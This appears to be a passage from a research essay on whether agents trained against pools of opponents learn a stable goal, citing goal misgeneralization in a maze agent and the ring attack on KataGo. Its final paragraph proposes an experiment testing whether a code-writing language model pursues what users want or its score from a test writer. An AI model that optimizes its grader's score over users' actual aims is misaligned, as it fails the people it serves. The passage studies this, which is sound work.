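There is still a strong argument for attributing one coherent goal to such an agent. The swings described above arise when the set of opponents is small and changes quickly. If the agent instead trains against a wide pool that changes slowly, the weights on the opponents hardly move, so the average outcome against the pool is effectively a fixed function of the agent. Training then resembles ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution, and "it maximizes its average result against opponents like these" accurately describes the implemented solution concept.

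We can calculate how stable the pool has to be to preserve the order of two learners. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 9 and one learner leads another by g on average. Replacing a share d of the pool can reduce that lead by at most 18d, which happens if the leader scored 9 and the other learner 0 against the old opponents, and those scores are swapped against the new ones. So the order can't change as long as d is less than g/18. With equal weights on the three tests, A leads B by 2, so replacing up to a ninth of the pool can't reverse their order, whatever the new opponents are.

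Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments offer some support, since programs from separate runs became somewhat more alike in how well they did against human-written programs. Attributing a goal also helps predict behavior. Someone who knows only that KataGo tries to win can predict far more about its play than someone who has studied its network weights but ignores the purpose of the game. Predictions based on that goal rarely fail, though the ring attack is an exception.

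But a stable pool fixes only the implemented concept. The mouse trained by domain randomization had a fixed distribution of mazes and still learned to go to the corner when other mazes were too rare. A wide pool helps only to the extent that it includes opponents against which the candidate goals lead to different behavior. In Nolfi and Pagliuca's comparison, drawing opponents from ten populations worked better than drawing them from one, which suggests that the pools coevolution builds can lack such opponents.

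The case is therefore convincing for the modest claim that a run with a wide and stable pool favors a definite average, but weaker for the claim that the agent has made that average its goal. Explicit search supplies the missing evidence in programs like KataGo, but for most trained networks it has to come from experiments.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

A designer can fairly easily check whether a pool acts as a fixed distribution by saving every opponent from a run, training new agents against the whole collection in random order and with fixed frequencies, and comparing their choices with the original agent's in unfamiliar situations. Even agents trained in the same way normally disagree somewhat, so the new agents also have to be compared with one another. If the original differs from the new agents more than they differ from one another, the order in which it met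 its opponents affected what it learned, and the average over the pool doesn't fully describe what training favored.

Testing which goal an agent has learned means changing one feature at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 positions in a single maze layout and recorded how well the agent did with each. An agent that has learned to find cheese succeeds wherever the cheese is reachable, while one that has learned to find the corner succeeds only when the cheese is there or on the way. The equivalent test for the predator is to add a moving object that isn't prey, or prey that keeps still.

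Testing the agent's attitude to risk requires a different experiment, in which the frequencies of the tests change and the agent has a chance to learn the new frequencies. An agent that maximizes an average on some scale should eventually change its choice as one test becomes rare, as in the choice between B and E. An agent that never changes its choice either follows a worst-case rule or isn't responding to frequencies at all. Replacing the options with new ones that have a different worst case can distinguish these two explanations, because only an agent that follows a worst-case rule will switch to the option that now has the best minimum.

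When an adversary defeats the agent, the agent's predictions can help explain why. If a Go program rates its position as winning until just before it loses a ring of stones, it has misjudged the board. If its estimate falls early and it keeps making the losing moves even though it rates other moves higher, something other than the estimated chance of winning is determining its choices.

The method of Højmark and colleagues could be adapted to language models that train against each other, such as a code writer and a test writer. One copy of the code writer would train on documents in which the test writer checks only for speed and users want correct results. Another copy would train on documents in which the test writer checks only for correct results and users want speed. In both cases, the code writer should follow the users if it pursues what they want and the test writer if it pursues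 its score. Repeating the measurement at several points in training would show whether the tendency to follow the test writer grows steadily or rises and falls as the test writer changes.
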